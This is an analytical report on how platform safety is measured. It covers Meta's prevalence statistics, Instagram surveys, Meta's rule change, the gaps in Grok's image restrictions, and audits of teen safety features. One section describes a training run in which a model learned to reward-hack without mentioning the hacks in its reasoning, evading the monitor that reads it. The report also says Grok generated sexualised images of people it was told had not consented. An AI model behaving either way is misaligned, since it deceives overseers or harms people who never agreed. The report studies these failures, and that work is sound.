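Meta still reports prevalence, and since 2025 it has also published "enforcement precision", which it defines as this report defines precision and estimates from samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. A precision of 91 percent means about one removal in eleven is a mistake. Both figures can be accurate, but the 0.1 percent sounds far better because its denominator includes all the content Meta did not remove.

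Prevalence stayed about the same in most areas in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, views of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of all views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used large language models to close gaps in its enforcement. Views of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributed to world events.

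Reported prevalence can also change because the measurement has changed. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent because Meta had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta has also said it will use AI to help measure prevalence. This may well make the estimates more accurate, but it will make them harder to compare with earlier ones unless the company labels some samples with both the old and new methods.

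### What Instagram's users said in 2021

Instagram's researchers also ran a survey called BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, a list of problems compiled from everything users had told the company. In slides that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024), they explained that they wanted the new survey because an existing one, TRIPS, concentrated on experiences that involved broken rules, and bad experiences had other causes as well.

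The survey ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021 and covered 22 issues. Each respondent was asked about five, drawn at random, and could answer that each had happened in the last seven days, had happened longer ago, or had never happened. Overall, 51.6 percent reported at least one of their five issues in the past week. The share was 54.1 percent among those aged 13 to 15, 57.3 percent at 16 and 17, and 31.2 percent at 45 and over, though only the 67.5 percent of respondents who finished the survey gave their age.

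The 51.6 percent is not the share of users who suffered a harm, because the list of issues includes not only bullying, hate, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, but also too many adverts, too many political posts, trouble posting a picture, and the app freezing or crashing. At least seven of the 22 issues are complaints about the product rather than about how other people behave. One of them, Instagram wrongly removing a post, is a side effect of the safeguards. When the researchers multiplied how many people had each issue by how often they had it, without weighting for severity, adverts ranked first, ahead of seeing somebody bullied.

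The figure is too low in one respect, because nobody answered all 22 questions. If every issue were equally common and occurred independently of the others, a 51.6 percent chance of having at least one of five would imply a 96 percent chance of having at least one of 22. Bad experiences probably cluster in the same people, so the real share is probably below 96 percent, but it must be above 51.6 percent. The rates for single issues are much more useful than either total.

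In the follow-up questions, 68.6 percent of respondents who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week said it had happened in direct messages, and 93.8 percent said they didn't know the sender. A prevalence figure based on posts in people's feeds would miss most of these advances.

### The comparison with a holdout

Instagram also sent the survey to a holdout group of users who had not received the changes its well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Comparing this group with the main group gives some idea of what those changes achieved. The researchers asked only the main group about issues that no team was working on in that period.

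The slides report significant differences on three issues. Users with the new features were less likely to have seen violent or disturbing images that bothered them, and less likely to have had difficulty posting. They were more likely to have had concerns about how Instagram might use their data. Adjusting for the number of comparisons did not change these results.

The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point, so on the other issues in the comparison, half a year of work probably changed the share of users affected by less than about a point. Both groups had all the older safeguards, so this result doesn't mean that Instagram's safeguards as a whole did little. A new feature may also take longer than half a year to have an effect. Still, a holdout can show whether people's experience differs because of what the company did, which prevalence can't.

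### Bejar's testimony

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the gap between what users experienced and what the company measured. He described that message to a Senate subcommittee two years later (Bejar 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*).

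According to Bejar, 51 percent of Instagram users said in surveys that they had had a bad experience in the past week. Of those, 1 percent reported the content, and 2 percent of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have had a bad experience, 51 would have reported it, and about one would have got the content taken down, which is 0.02 percent of those with a bad experience.

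The 0.02 percent is not Instagram's coverage of harm. Nobody can report a crash as offending content, so some of the 5,100 had nothing to report. The calculation also leaves out harm that the company prevented by removing posts before people saw them. But even if nine in ten of the bad experiences were of a kind that reporting can't fix, and every report came from the remaining tenth, the rate would be only 0.2 percent, so reporting still resolved very little of what users disliked.

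Some of the figures Bejar first sent to executives were too high. The initial data showed that 24.4 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, which Instagram's researchers later revised to 13 percent. Two other estimates for this age group apparently came down too. Initially, 21.8 percent had been bullied and 39.4 percent had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. The slides in the court exhibit give 14.4 percent of boys and 8.6 percent of girls for bullying, and 14.6 percent of boys and 27.4 percent of girls for feeling worse. An almost twofold error is a serious weakness in survey evidence, but 13 percent in a single week would still be alarming, and prevalence would not have shown it.

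Reports are also an imperfect measure of harm, because their number depends on the reporting form. At Facebook before 2015, Bejar's team rebuilt the reporting process for teenagers, asking what was happening and how they felt in words that teenagers had helped to choose. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11 to 82 percent, even though the new version had more steps. A company that improves its form may therefore receive more reports without any increase in harm. *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Meta recently made illegal content easier to flag in the EU, so a rise in reports there would be hard to interpret. Changing a form can also reduce the number of reports moderators have to review, as happened when Facebook let teenagers say that somebody was simply being annoying.

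About a decade ago, Bejar's team at Facebook found that well over 90 percent of the issues people reported did not break the company's rules. Half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense involved content that looked benign to outsiders. When the team asked the people who had posted the reported content, 90 percent said they had not meant to upset anyone. These findings do not measure Instagram today, but the mechanism is general. Whether a photograph hurts someone can depend on a history that only the people involved know and that no reviewer can see in the picture.

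### Harm that breaks no rule

One could conclude that the platform isn't responsible for this sort of harm. The person who posted the party photographs did nothing wrong, and it would be absurd to remove the photographs because an absent friend was hurt. If "harm" means anything that upsets somebody, almost any post could qualify, and a company that tried to prevent all of it would have to censor ordinary posts. With rules, users at least know in advance what they may say.

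This is a strong argument against removing such posts, but platforms have other options. Bejar opposes censorship, and his proposals don't require a moderator to decide that the photographs were bad. He wants platforms to let people say that a message is unwanted, to help them deal with it whether or not it broke a rule, and to tell senders privately how their messages came across. He also wants companies to survey teenagers regularly and publish the results.

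It seems reasonable to hold a platform more responsible the more its design contributes to a harm. When an adult stranger sends a sexual message to a 13-year-old, the platform has supplied the means of contact and could restrict it even if the wording of the message broke no rule. A platform also contributes when it keeps recommending pictures that make a girl feel worse about her body, even if no single picture is at fault. The case for holding the platform responsible is weakest when a friend's ordinary post hurts for reasons the company could not have known. Even then, counting the experience takes little effort and might show that a different design would help.

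Companies can also be held liable for what they say about safety. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. Morgan Lee of the Associated Press writes that the jury considered specific statements by Zuckerberg and other executives, along with allegations that Meta had failed to disclose what it knew. The verdict suggests that a company takes a legal risk if it describes its platform as safe while its own research shows otherwise, though it doesn't establish a duty to prevent every harm that involves no rule violation.

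### Meta's 2025 rule change

A company that counts only rule violations can reduce its measured harm by loosening its rules. On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its policy on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new texts for Open Terms Archive, which tracks such documents. The new version allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It also drops bans on describing women as household objects and on calling transgender people "it". Meta kept its bans on other slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial, as Fortune (2025) reported, but deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote violence offline.

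Meta argued that the old rules suppressed legitimate debate. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, said it was wrong that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms. Zuckerberg said that even a 1 percent error rate would mean censoring millions of people, according to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025). For less severe violations, Meta now also relies more on users to report a post before it acts, and it requires more confidence before it removes anything.

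Removals then fell steeply. Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful items in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that the number fell 79 percent, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. In July 2026, an Australian royal commission asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, what could plausibly explain the drop, and he said he did not know.

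Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the drop. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. If the error rate for hate speech was similar, correcting every mistake would have reduced 5.8 million removals to between 4.6 and 5.2 million. The rest of the drop must have come from the narrower rule, weaker detection, or a decline in hate speech.

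Yet Meta reported that prevalence remained largely unchanged for most kinds of violation in the first quarter of 2025, apart from small increases in bullying and in violent content on Facebook. It later said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. That could be true even if users were seeing much more of what Meta used to ban, as an invented example shows.

| Per million views | Before the change | After the change |
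|---|---|---|
| Views of content that both versions of the rule ban | 300 | 500 |
| Views of content that only the old rule banned | 200 | 400 |
| Prevalence under the rule in force | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Prevalence under the old rule | 0.05% | 0.09% |

Here prevalence is flat although views of what used to count as hate speech have risen by 80 percent. If the amount of such content had stayed the same, the narrower rule alone would have cut prevalence to 0.03 percent. So when prevalence stays flat after a rule is narrowed, the harm covered by the old rule may have increased, and the flat figure is perhaps weak evidence that it did. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* (2025) quotes an internal message in which a member of Meta's policy team, defending the change, said the company expected people to see more content that offended them.

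### Whether hateful content increased

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and the six months after Meta changed its speech rules. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that threats against lawmakers in both parties quadrupled. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that the group used an AI system to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000, violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, and bullying or harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

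Because the researchers applied the new rules to both periods, these increases are in content that Meta still bans. They do not contradict Meta's claim about prevalence, since comments on politicians' posts are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The published figures are counts of comments rather than percentages, so some of the rise may reflect more commenting overall. But the earlier period included a presidential election, which makes it harder to dismiss a fourfold rise as ordinary political anger. Facebook probably became more hostile, at least for members of Congress.

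The evidence about users in general is weaker. In *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025) surveyed 7,032 people for the advocacy groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD. 72 percent of respondents said that harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, 66 percent had witnessed some, and about a quarter had been targets.

The three groups recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, because they wanted to reach the people Meta's rules are meant to protect and feared that trolls would distort an open survey. Sherman and colleagues say that the results do not apply to all Meta users. Most respondents lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, their average age was about 50, and the groups could not rule out duplicate answers. There was no survey from before the change to compare with, so respondents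 judged the trend from memory, and many had presumably heard about the new rules from the organisations running the survey. The survey is good evidence that thousands of people felt less safe, but it can't show how much the content changed.

Meta's reviewers already label samples of what people see. If they labeled the same samples under both the old rule and the new one, the difference between the results would show how much of the flat prevalence was due to the change of definition.

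## Where a safeguard's scope ends

When Meta rewrote its hate speech policy, it changed which posts its safeguards had to catch. The wording of a rule is only one limit on a safeguard's scope. A safeguard can meet its specification and still apply to only some products, protect only the user, check only one message at a time, or respond to a sign of the harm rather than the harm itself.

### By product: X's curbs on Grok

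A safeguard has a product boundary when it covers one way of using a system but leaves open another way of causing the same harm.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it on the social network X or through a separate website and app. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of its output, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. Oh estimated that the account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or 85 percent of all the images it made. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

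The first restriction came on 9 January, when Grok's account began telling users without a subscription that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". CNN found that the limit applied only to requests made by tagging Grok in a post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X pictures, and Grok's website and app still made images for free. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also reported that the app remained open to non-subscribers. Nolan, however, wrote that the vast majority of users could no longer access the feature, which is a natural way to read Grok's message.

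The restriction was weak even where it applied. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The deepfakes expert Henry Ajder doubted that payment details would identify offenders, since people can give false information. He also pointed out that the limit did not change the model.

On 14 January X announced two more measures in a statement, which Kapoor (2026) quotes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. It said it had also blocked all users from generating such images through the Grok account and "Grok in X" in jurisdictions where they are illegal. The quoted passages do not mention Grok's separate website or app.

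| Way of using Grok | From 9 January | Added on 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging Grok's account in a post | Subscribers only | No editing of real people into revealing clothing; no generating such images where illegal |
| "Edit image" button on X | Open to everyone | Blocked where illegal, if the button counts as "Grok in X" |
| Separate website and app | Open to everyone | Nothing in the quoted passages |

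Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

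The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent between the two rounds, but this is weak evidence that xAI had changed anything. If the prompts were independent and Grok had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in ten. The test also does not show how many images came through routes the restrictions left open and how many were produced because the restrictions failed.

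It is hard to tell whether the open app reflects a rule that was too narrow or the company's failure to apply a broad one. Suppose half of the harmful images come from the account and half from the app, and a filter catches 90 percent of those on the account. If the specification covers only the account, the scope share is 0.5 and the reach is 1. If the specification limits all image generation, as Grok's message implied, the scope share is 1 and the reach is 0.5. Coverage is 45 percent in both cases.

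The measures may still have prevented a lot of harm. The Independent reports that Grok's public account stopped producing sexualised images in such large numbers. Those were also the images strangers were most likely to see, because the account posted them directly to X. But Oh counted only the account's images, so her figure gives no baseline for the website and app, and some users may have moved there when the account refused.

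Regulators' first reactions were inconclusive. Ofcom called the changes "a welcome development" but continued to investigate X. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes and announced an investigation on 26 January. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Ofcom and California were still investigating in early February.

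### By person: the schoolgirls of Almendralejo

Many safeguards for children work through the child's own account. They check the user's age, filter what the user sees, or let a parent supervise. This limits their scope to the people they act on, even though the harm can affect others.

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that controls on the user cannot deal with this case because the girls never used the app. Switching on every parental control on the girls' phones would not have prevented any of the images.

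The argument is slightly too strong, because the people who made the images were students too, and an effective age check might have kept them out of the app. A control on users can protect a third party if it stops the person who would harm her. But an age check would not stop an adult from making the same pictures. To work regardless of who the user is, a safeguard has to act on the image. Jiao and colleagues recommend verifying that the person depicted consents and restricting what the tool will generate.

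Consent is difficult to verify because the tool usually has only the user's word for it. In the Reuters test, the photographs showed the reporters themselves, who had presumably agreed to take part, although the prompts stated the opposite. Grok could not detect this, and it should have refused based on the information it had. But a rule that relies on what users say about consent will fail once they learn to lie about it.

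A ban on editing photographs to undress any real person avoids the problem. It would stop an adult from altering her own holiday photograph this way, but that seems a small loss compared with protecting people who have no say in how the tool works. A ban on all editing of photographs of real people would block far more edits, most of them harmless.

### By time: dependency and long conversations

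A safeguard's time boundary is the longest stretch of activity it examines at once. Many chatbot filters examine one message or reply at a time, as do many safety benchmarks.

Some harms develop slowly. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who had a relationship with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI for several months before he died by suicide. They argue that such a relationship can do harm even if no single reply breaks a rule. A message in which the character says it missed the user is harmless by itself, but thousands of them might draw a lonely teenager away from his friends. If every reply is acceptable, a filter for bad replies has nothing to catch. Its detection rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), yet a company that reported no violations would appear to have a perfect record.

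The Character.AI case only partly illustrates this, because Jiao and colleagues also list the lack of any crisis response to signs of self-harm as a contributing failure. A filter on single messages can look for those signs, so it might have prompted help even though it could not detect the dependency. The case is also drawn from press reports, which cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

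Long conversations can also weaken a safeguard within its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. The model might point a user to a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In that case the model fails to meet its specification, and developers can address the failure by training and testing the model on longer conversations. But users could still become dependent on a model that gave an acceptable reply every time.

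Jiao and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sessions, letting guardians see some of what is happening, and requiring escalation when there are signs of danger. But a session still covers a fairly short time. If a teenager opens a new chat every evening for three months, the provider evaluates about ninety conversations separately. To find a pattern of dependency, it has to connect them and decide what counts as dependency.

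A monitor that looks for dependency over a long period will often flag the wrong users, because dependency is rare. If 1 percent of teenage users are becoming dependent, and the monitor flags 90 percent of them along with 10 percent of everyone else, only one flag in twelve is correct. That might be good enough for a suggestion to take a break, but probably not for a call to the user's parents. The provider would also have to analyse months of a child's most private conversations. Given these drawbacks, it isn't obvious how long a period the monitor should cover.

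### By measured behaviour: training on a model's reasoning

Harm is often hard to observe directly, so many safeguards respond to a sign of it and miss any harm that occurs without that sign. They can miss a lot when the sign is only evidence of the harm, but they miss little when the two are nearly the same, as with a threatening message, where the words themselves cause the harm.

In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for conversations with AI models, on 65 education-related prompts that Kong classed as unsafe. The filters caught only 48 to 51 percent. More than half of the prompts concerned academic dishonesty, and two of the filters passed a request for a way to cheat on a maths test. Since the developers trained Llama Guard on a list of safety risks, they may not have meant it to catch cheating. If so, the low figures reflect the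 filter's scope more than its ability to detect what it was built for. The test was small, and another AI model wrote the prompts.

A safeguard can also weaken the connection between the sign and the harm. Developers train AI models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears there, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it.

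That may change if training puts direct pressure on the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on one such training run. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

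Suppose there were 100 hacks at the beginning, and that their number grew in line with those features of the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could have caught at most 89 percent of hacks at the start but only 64 percent at the end. Anyone who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. (The 61 percent measures how often the terms appeared, so it need not match the fall in the number of hacks the model mentioned.)

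This is an example of displacement. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so when mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, a model can learn either to give up the shortcut or to take it without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the share of hacks left unmentioned would otherwise have stayed at 11.2 percent, the penalty for mentioning them moved about 25 of every 100 hacks beyond the monitor's scope.

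In a similar run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions. That pressure may not have caused the 26 percent rise, since reward hacking can become more common during training anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

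Google could detect the displacement because it also examined the solutions, so it could measure hacking without relying on the model's admissions. The result gives developers a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without that penalty, more mentions of shortcuts will remain in the reasoning, which may look worse to an outsider but gives a monitor a better chance of finding the shortcuts.

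### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

The cases so far show how harm gets past each boundary but not how often it does. Jiao and colleagues provide some evidence on frequency from 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 incidents from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involve chatbots as well as recommendation algorithms, facial recognition in schools and a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus.

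After a pilot, two team members independently coded each remaining incident and resolved disagreements by consensus. They recorded the kind of harm to individuals, the kind of harm to society, and one primary failure, meaning the one most directly involved in the harm.

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share | Largest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 58.5% | Violation of the norms of the setting (398) |
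| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 14.7% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% | Leaks of private information |

The table records the failure closest to the harm, which may not be the best place to prevent it. Jiao and colleagues class Almendralejo as malicious use, yet they recommend restricting what the image tool generates. They class Snapchat's My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as a violation of the norms of its setting, but a model that adapted its answers to the age on the account might have avoided those conversations. The 196 incidents in the third row are therefore not the only ones better models could have prevented, and the scope share of model-level safeguards could be considerably higher than 15 percent.

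Assigning only one failure to each incident can also overstate the model's role. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues count this as a model failure, though they think it was severe because of the procedure around the detector, in which nobody confirmed the alarm before armed police responded.

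On a random sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, was 0.73 for the harm categories and 0.67 for the failure categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual standard for firm conclusions is above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders had most trouble separating violations of norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the smaller categories.

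The larger problem is that these counts include only incidents that became public. A journalist can report an arrest or a set of fake nudes, but dependency that builds slowly in private rarely produces a single event to report. Over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design was the primary failure in 146 incidents, but the true proportion could be much higher. One product can also account for many incidents, and the repositories rely mostly on English-language sources.

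The study is more useful for showing that a narrow set of safeguards would miss well-documented harms. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The coders attributed only 100 of these to malicious use, compared with 138 to violations of norms and 78 to breaches of regulation. A company that dealt only with malicious users would probably fail to address much of this harm. However, the study did not record whether the harmed child had used the system, so it cannot show how many of the 447 incidents involved children who, like the girls in Almendralejo, had not.

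### Whether one safeguard should cover everything

A company could reply that nobody should expect a single safeguard to cover every harm. A smoke alarm that cannot detect burglars is not defective, and a hash matcher is worth having even though it does nothing about grooming. Jiao and colleagues would agree with this much. The control that mattered was what the image tool would produce in Almendralejo, the design of the interaction in the Character.AI case, and the school's procedure near Baltimore. The researchers found no single point of intervention that would have dealt with all three, and they recommend several layers.

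A company that adds safeguards may gain very little if they all have the same scope. Suppose three filters run everywhere, and each has a fifth of the harm in scope and catches 90 percent of that fifth. If all three have the same fifth in scope and miss cases independently, together they catch 99.9 percent of that fifth, but still only about 20 percent of all the harm. If their scopes are three separate fifths, they catch 54 percent of all the harm.

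Jiao and colleagues describe how safeguards can leave a harm uncovered in a companion app built on a general-purpose model. The app store gives the app an age rating, and the provider asks users their age, often requires parental consent, and forbids sexual material involving minors. However, a child can give a false age, and the store's rating does not restrict what happens inside the app. The safety checks examine one turn at a time, and none of the safeguards addresses a dependency that grows over weeks.

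How far the reply excuses a company also depends on who controls the part the safeguard doesn't cover. In Almendralejo, the app's maker, the messaging services and the school each controlled a different part of the problem, so it would be unreasonable to blame any one of them for not covering all of it. Grok is a much easier case because the account, the edit button, the website and the app all gave access to xAI's own image generator, and the company could have applied the same restriction to all of them.

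## Whether safety features work as described and reach the people they are for

Social media companies advertise dozens of safety features for teenagers, such as private accounts, filters for insults and reminders to take a break. Audits often count features that don't work and features that few teenagers use in a single failure rate. A feature can also have no effect even if it works and is active on every teenager's account, as when a break reminder appears on time and every teenager dismisses it.

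### An audit of Instagram's tools for teenagers

Arturo Bejar, the former head of user safety at Facebook, tested Instagram's features in March 2025. Researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him on a second round in June and July. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published that September, gives the results. The researchers started from a page on Meta's website with 53 entries. The entries were press releases, some about discontinued tools or changes to older ones. The researchers tested 47, leaving out four not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons.

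They used test accounts to pose as a teenager, a supervising parent, and adults or teenagers trying to reach or harass a teenager. They then gave each tool a colour.

| Rating | Main criteria | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or a user could get round it in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works, but the user has to find it and switch it on, or it reduces the harm without preventing it | 9 (19%) |
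| Green | Works as described and is on by default or offered without being asked for | 8 (17%) |

The yellow rating mixes reach with effect. A filter that removed 80 percent of insults could be yellow because it only reduced the harm, while a tool that always prevented a minor nuisance could be green. The red rating is also mixed. The testers could not trigger nine of the red tools at all, and they easily got round another 20. (Those counts add up to 29, one short of the total.)

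One feature did not work as described. In 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message under-18s who did not follow them, but in March 2025 an adult test account could still do so. Meta had fixed this by the summer. However, Instagram kept recommending adult strangers for the teenage accounts to follow, and adults may message teenagers who follow them. The feature now does what Meta promised, but it does not cover a kind of contact that Instagram encourages.

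The result for Hidden Words, which filters offensive language, is harder to classify. One teenage test account sent another a message telling the recipient to kill herself, and Instagram delivered it without a warning. According to the Associated Press' *Instagram’s ‘Deliberate Design Choices’ Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises*, Meta replied that the tool was only meant to filter message requests, not all messages. Meta's promise, as Fairplay quotes it, mentions only comments and message requests, so this is a good reply if the two accounts were already connected. But the testers also tried the feature on a comment, and Hidden Words did not hide it.

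Meta complained more broadly that the audit judged tools by what the auditors wanted them to do rather than by what the company had promised. This is partly true. The audit criticised a comment-hiding tool because it did not let users say why they had hidden a comment, which Meta had never said it would do. The missing function does not make the tool broken, though it may still matter to a parent deciding whether Instagram is safe.

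Meta also said, according to the Associated Press, that its protections had reduced the sensitive content teenagers saw, the unwanted contact they received and their use of Instagram at night. The audit did not measure these effects, and Fairplay states that its tests cannot show how often teenagers encounter each harm. Fairplay nevertheless guesses, based on Instagram's size, that the messaging fault may have allowed tens or even hundreds of thousands of high-risk interactions. Meta gave no figures, so its statement does not settle the question either. Meta and Fairplay could both be right if the few tools that work prevent much of the harm.

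Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, which were among the groups behind the audit, had an interest in its outcome because they campaign for stricter regulation. The introduction calls for new laws in the United States and Britain, though Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write that passage. The testers recorded their screens, so they are unlikely to have invented failures, but the campaign for regulation may well have influenced how strictly they graded.

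### Broken, buried and missing features on four platforms

In June 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, also a joint project of the two universities, published a larger audit. The researchers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, they tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over seven months, with support from the Heat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for child safety online. The Heat Initiative also co-published the study, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*.

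According to MobileSyrup, the testers imitated three kinds of user: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round restrictions, and a malicious adult. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the totals, separated below by whether the features work as described and whether they reach the people they are for.

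| Result | Features | Works as described? | Can a child realistically use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Buried only | 8 | Yes | No |
| Broken only | 22 | No | Yes |
| Broken and buried | 12 | No | No |
| Missing | 9 | No | No |

Of the 86 safety features, 51 (59 percent) failed. Half of the 86 did what the companies said, but eight of those 43 still failed, only because they were too hard to find or set up. Moving every hard-to-find feature to an obvious place would raise the number of successes from 35 to 43. Repairing every broken feature without moving any would raise it to 57.

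The "broken" features included ones that a child could easily get round, and some of these may have met a narrow specification. Many filters relied on a list of blocked search terms, so a misspelled word got past them. Such a filter would meet a specification to block the listed words, but not one to stop teenagers finding material that promotes eating disorders. Instagram even suggested misspelled alternatives that could avoid the restrictions when someone using a child's account began typing "eating disorder", Egypt Independent reports.

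Companies often leave their specifications vague. Lexie Matsumoto, one of the researchers, said in The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026) that company statements used phrases such as "We make it difficult" without describing the measures. To test such a promise, a tester must first decide how difficult is difficult enough, and the company can dispute that standard.

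Snap objected that the researchers were deliberately trying to bypass its safeguards and so did not represent typical users. That objection would be reasonable for an estimate of how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use, but a safeguard against predatory adults has to work against people who try to bypass it. Some of the Snapchat failures also needed no special effort. Adult accounts could find teenagers by searching for their usernames, and the app often recommended strangers to teenagers. The New York Times reproduced both findings nearly a month after the researchers had reported them to the company.

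The researchers found that TikTok suggested searches such as "how to pretend to eat your food" to a teenage account. TikTok said its own review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. When a Times reporter tested the app in late June, it no longer suggested those searches, but after a few searches about dieting, its feed still recommended posts that glorified extreme weight loss.

### What the 35 successes show about harm

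A feature succeeds in this audit if it works and a child can use it, but success does not show how much harm the feature prevents. Instagram makes new teenage accounts private by default, and TikTok gives users under 13 a version in which they cannot comment or send messages. Laura Edelson, who led the study, concludes that safe defaults and removing risky services both work very well. This seems right as a point about design, because neither depends on a child finding a setting or a filter recognising every insult.

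The restricted version of TikTok protects only children whom the app treats as under 13. Malwarebytes' *How safe are kids using social media?*, a test of a dozen technology providers commissioned by a security company, found that most services worked well when children used the accounts designed for them, but that problems arose quickly when a child used the wrong type of account.

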